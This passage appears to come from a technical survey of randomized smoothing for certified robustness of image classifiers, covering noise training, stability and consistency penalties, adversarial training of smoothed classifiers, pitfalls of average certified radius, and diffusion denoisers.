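Gao and colleagues, like Mohapatra and colleagues, asked why smoothed classifiers lose accuracy even after noise training. Gao and colleagues model a noise-trained network as a vote among the training examples, each weighted by its noise density at the input, which is again the kernel formula. They prove that this vote can reproduce any labeling of the training set below a critical noise level but not above it. Above that level, for instance, a single example whose label differs from all the others can be outvoted at its own position.

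The critical noise level can be high. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, and one of them lies at distance 10 from all the others. Together, the others outweigh it only when σ exceeds 10/√(2 ln 49,999), or about 2.1. The result therefore cannot easily explain why accuracy already falls at σ = 0.25. It agrees better with their experiments that included randomly labelled images, in which more noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy but considerably lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

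Mohapatra and colleagues studied how smoothing shrinks the region that a classifier assigns to a class. A ball of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50 dimensions, because the typical length of the noise grows with √d. Regions shaped like narrow cones also shrink. The researchers conclude that if a class region lies within the ball that encloses all valid images, no point in it can have a certificate once σ reaches 0.708, in any dimension.

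Cohen and colleagues reported 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. The decision regions of a noise-trained network must therefore extend well beyond the valid images, into the space where noisy copies fall. Bayes' rule predicts this for regions surrounded by empty space.

The growth is uneven, however. In tests by Mohapatra and colleagues, accuracy at σ = 1 was 22 percent for the worst class and 73 percent for the best. A smoothed classifier can have acceptable average accuracy and still misclassify most images of cats. Averaging the training loss over 10 noisy copies of each image raised the worst class to 28 percent, but 50 copies lowered it to 3 percent. Using more copies gives a more precise estimate of the same objective, so the drop probably comes from the optimization.

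### Penalties for disagreement

Plain noise training asks only that each noisy copy receive the right label. Li and colleagues used stability training, which adds a penalty when the predictions on the clean image and on a noisy copy differ:

loss + γ · ( −Σ_c p_c(x) ln p_c(x + ξ) )

where p_c is the probability of class c and γ sets the strength. The penalty gives no guarantee by itself. Its aim is to widen the gap between the top two vote shares, which increases the certified radius. The penalty needs no label. For clean probabilities (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.55 if the noisy copy gives (0.6, 0.4) and 0.33 if the copy agrees exactly.

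For small noise, the part of the penalty that measures disagreement averages to (σ²/2) Tr(Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J), the same gradient penalty as before for cross-entropy. The curvature term is exactly zero because the target is now the network's own clean prediction, so the prediction error at x is zero. At large σ, the clean prediction is a less natural target, since the smoothed classifier never uses the network on clean images.

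Consistency penalties compare the noisy copies with one another instead. Let p̄ be the network's average prediction over the noise. The penalty is the mean over noisy copies of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ_c p̄_c ln( p̄_c / p_c(x + ξ) )

which is zero only when all copies receive the same prediction. Two copies with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have the average (0.7, 0.3) and a penalty of 0.118.

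For each class, the gap between the noise-training loss and the smoothed loss is ln p̄_c minus the mean of ln p_c(x + ξ). The consistency penalty is the average of these gaps over the classes, weighted by p̄_c, so reducing it tightens the Jensen bound that justifies noise training. The penalty cannot replace the labels, because it is zero when all noisy copies of an input receive the same wrong prediction.

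### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Salman and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), combined noise training with adversarial training. For each image, they searched for a perturbation δ that increased the loss of the smoothed classifier, −ln of the mean of p(x + δ + ξ) over the noise ξ, rather than the loss of the network itself. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

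The choice of loss changes the direction of the attack. The gradient of the smoothed loss is an average of the gradients at the noisy copies, weighted in proportion to each copy's p. The ordinary noise-training loss would weight all copies equally. With one copy at p = 0.99 and another at 0.001, the smoothed loss puts 99.9 percent of the weight on the first. An attack on the smoothed loss therefore concentrates on the copies that the network still classifies correctly, whose classification it has to change.

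With ten attack steps and eight noise draws per step, each training image takes 88 forward and backward passes, compared with one for plain noise training.

### Why average certified radius misleads

Researchers often compare training methods by average certified radius, the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. This avoids having to choose a radius, but a useless classifier can score well. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right on a tenth of the test set. If it votes on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, all the votes agree, so each correctly classified image has a certified radius of 3.81σ and the average is 0.381σ. The table compares this average with those of the noise-trained networks of Mohapatra and colleagues.

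| σ | Noise training, all images | Noise training, correct images only | Constant classifier, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.38 |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.57 |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.14 |

The constant classifier scores highest once σ reaches 1.5, and its score grows without limit as σ increases. Averaging over only the correctly classified images is even worse, because that average rises even as accuracy drops sharply.

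The measure also favours easy images at ordinary noise levels. The radius is proportional to Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is steep near 1, so a small gain in the vote share p_A raises the radius 15 times as much at p_A = 0.99 as at p_A = 0.5. A training method can therefore raise its average by improving on images that are already safe and neglecting difficult ones. Reporting certified accuracy at several fixed radii, with σ stated, shows when this has happened.

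### Denoising before classification

A smoothed classifier does not need a noise-trained image classifier if another network removes the noise first. Carlini and colleagues (2022) placed a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model learns to recover an image x from mixtures of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a runs from 1 (no noise) towards 0. Multiplying a noisy copy x + ξ by √a gives this form if (1 − a)/a = σ². Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the noise, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1 and a = 0.5. One denoising step then produces the image to classify.

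This system still uses noise training, because the denoiser learns from noisy inputs, with the clean image as its target and squared error as its loss. By the kernel formula, its ideal output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability given the noisy image. This average is blurred when many images are plausible, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs may misclassify it.

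The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues can be compared at equal noise with the fixed-σ results of Sun and colleagues (2025), who used a diffusion denoiser. The figures are certified accuracy in percent.

| σ | Radius | Noise training, 2019 | Denoiser and large classifier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 57 | 74.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 46 | 64.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 44 | 56.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 19 | 24.0 |

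The gain is 18 points at radius 0.5 but 5 at radius 2.0. Some of the gain comes from the much larger classifier, so the table does not isolate the effect of denoising.

Training the classifier to handle the denoiser's output helps further. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained networks this way in 2025 and got the highest certified accuracy in the earlier ImageNet comparison, but they chose σ separately for each radius, so the gain at equal noise is less certain. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reported higher accuracy in 2026, but some of the improvement may come from its new way of computing certificates and not from a better network.
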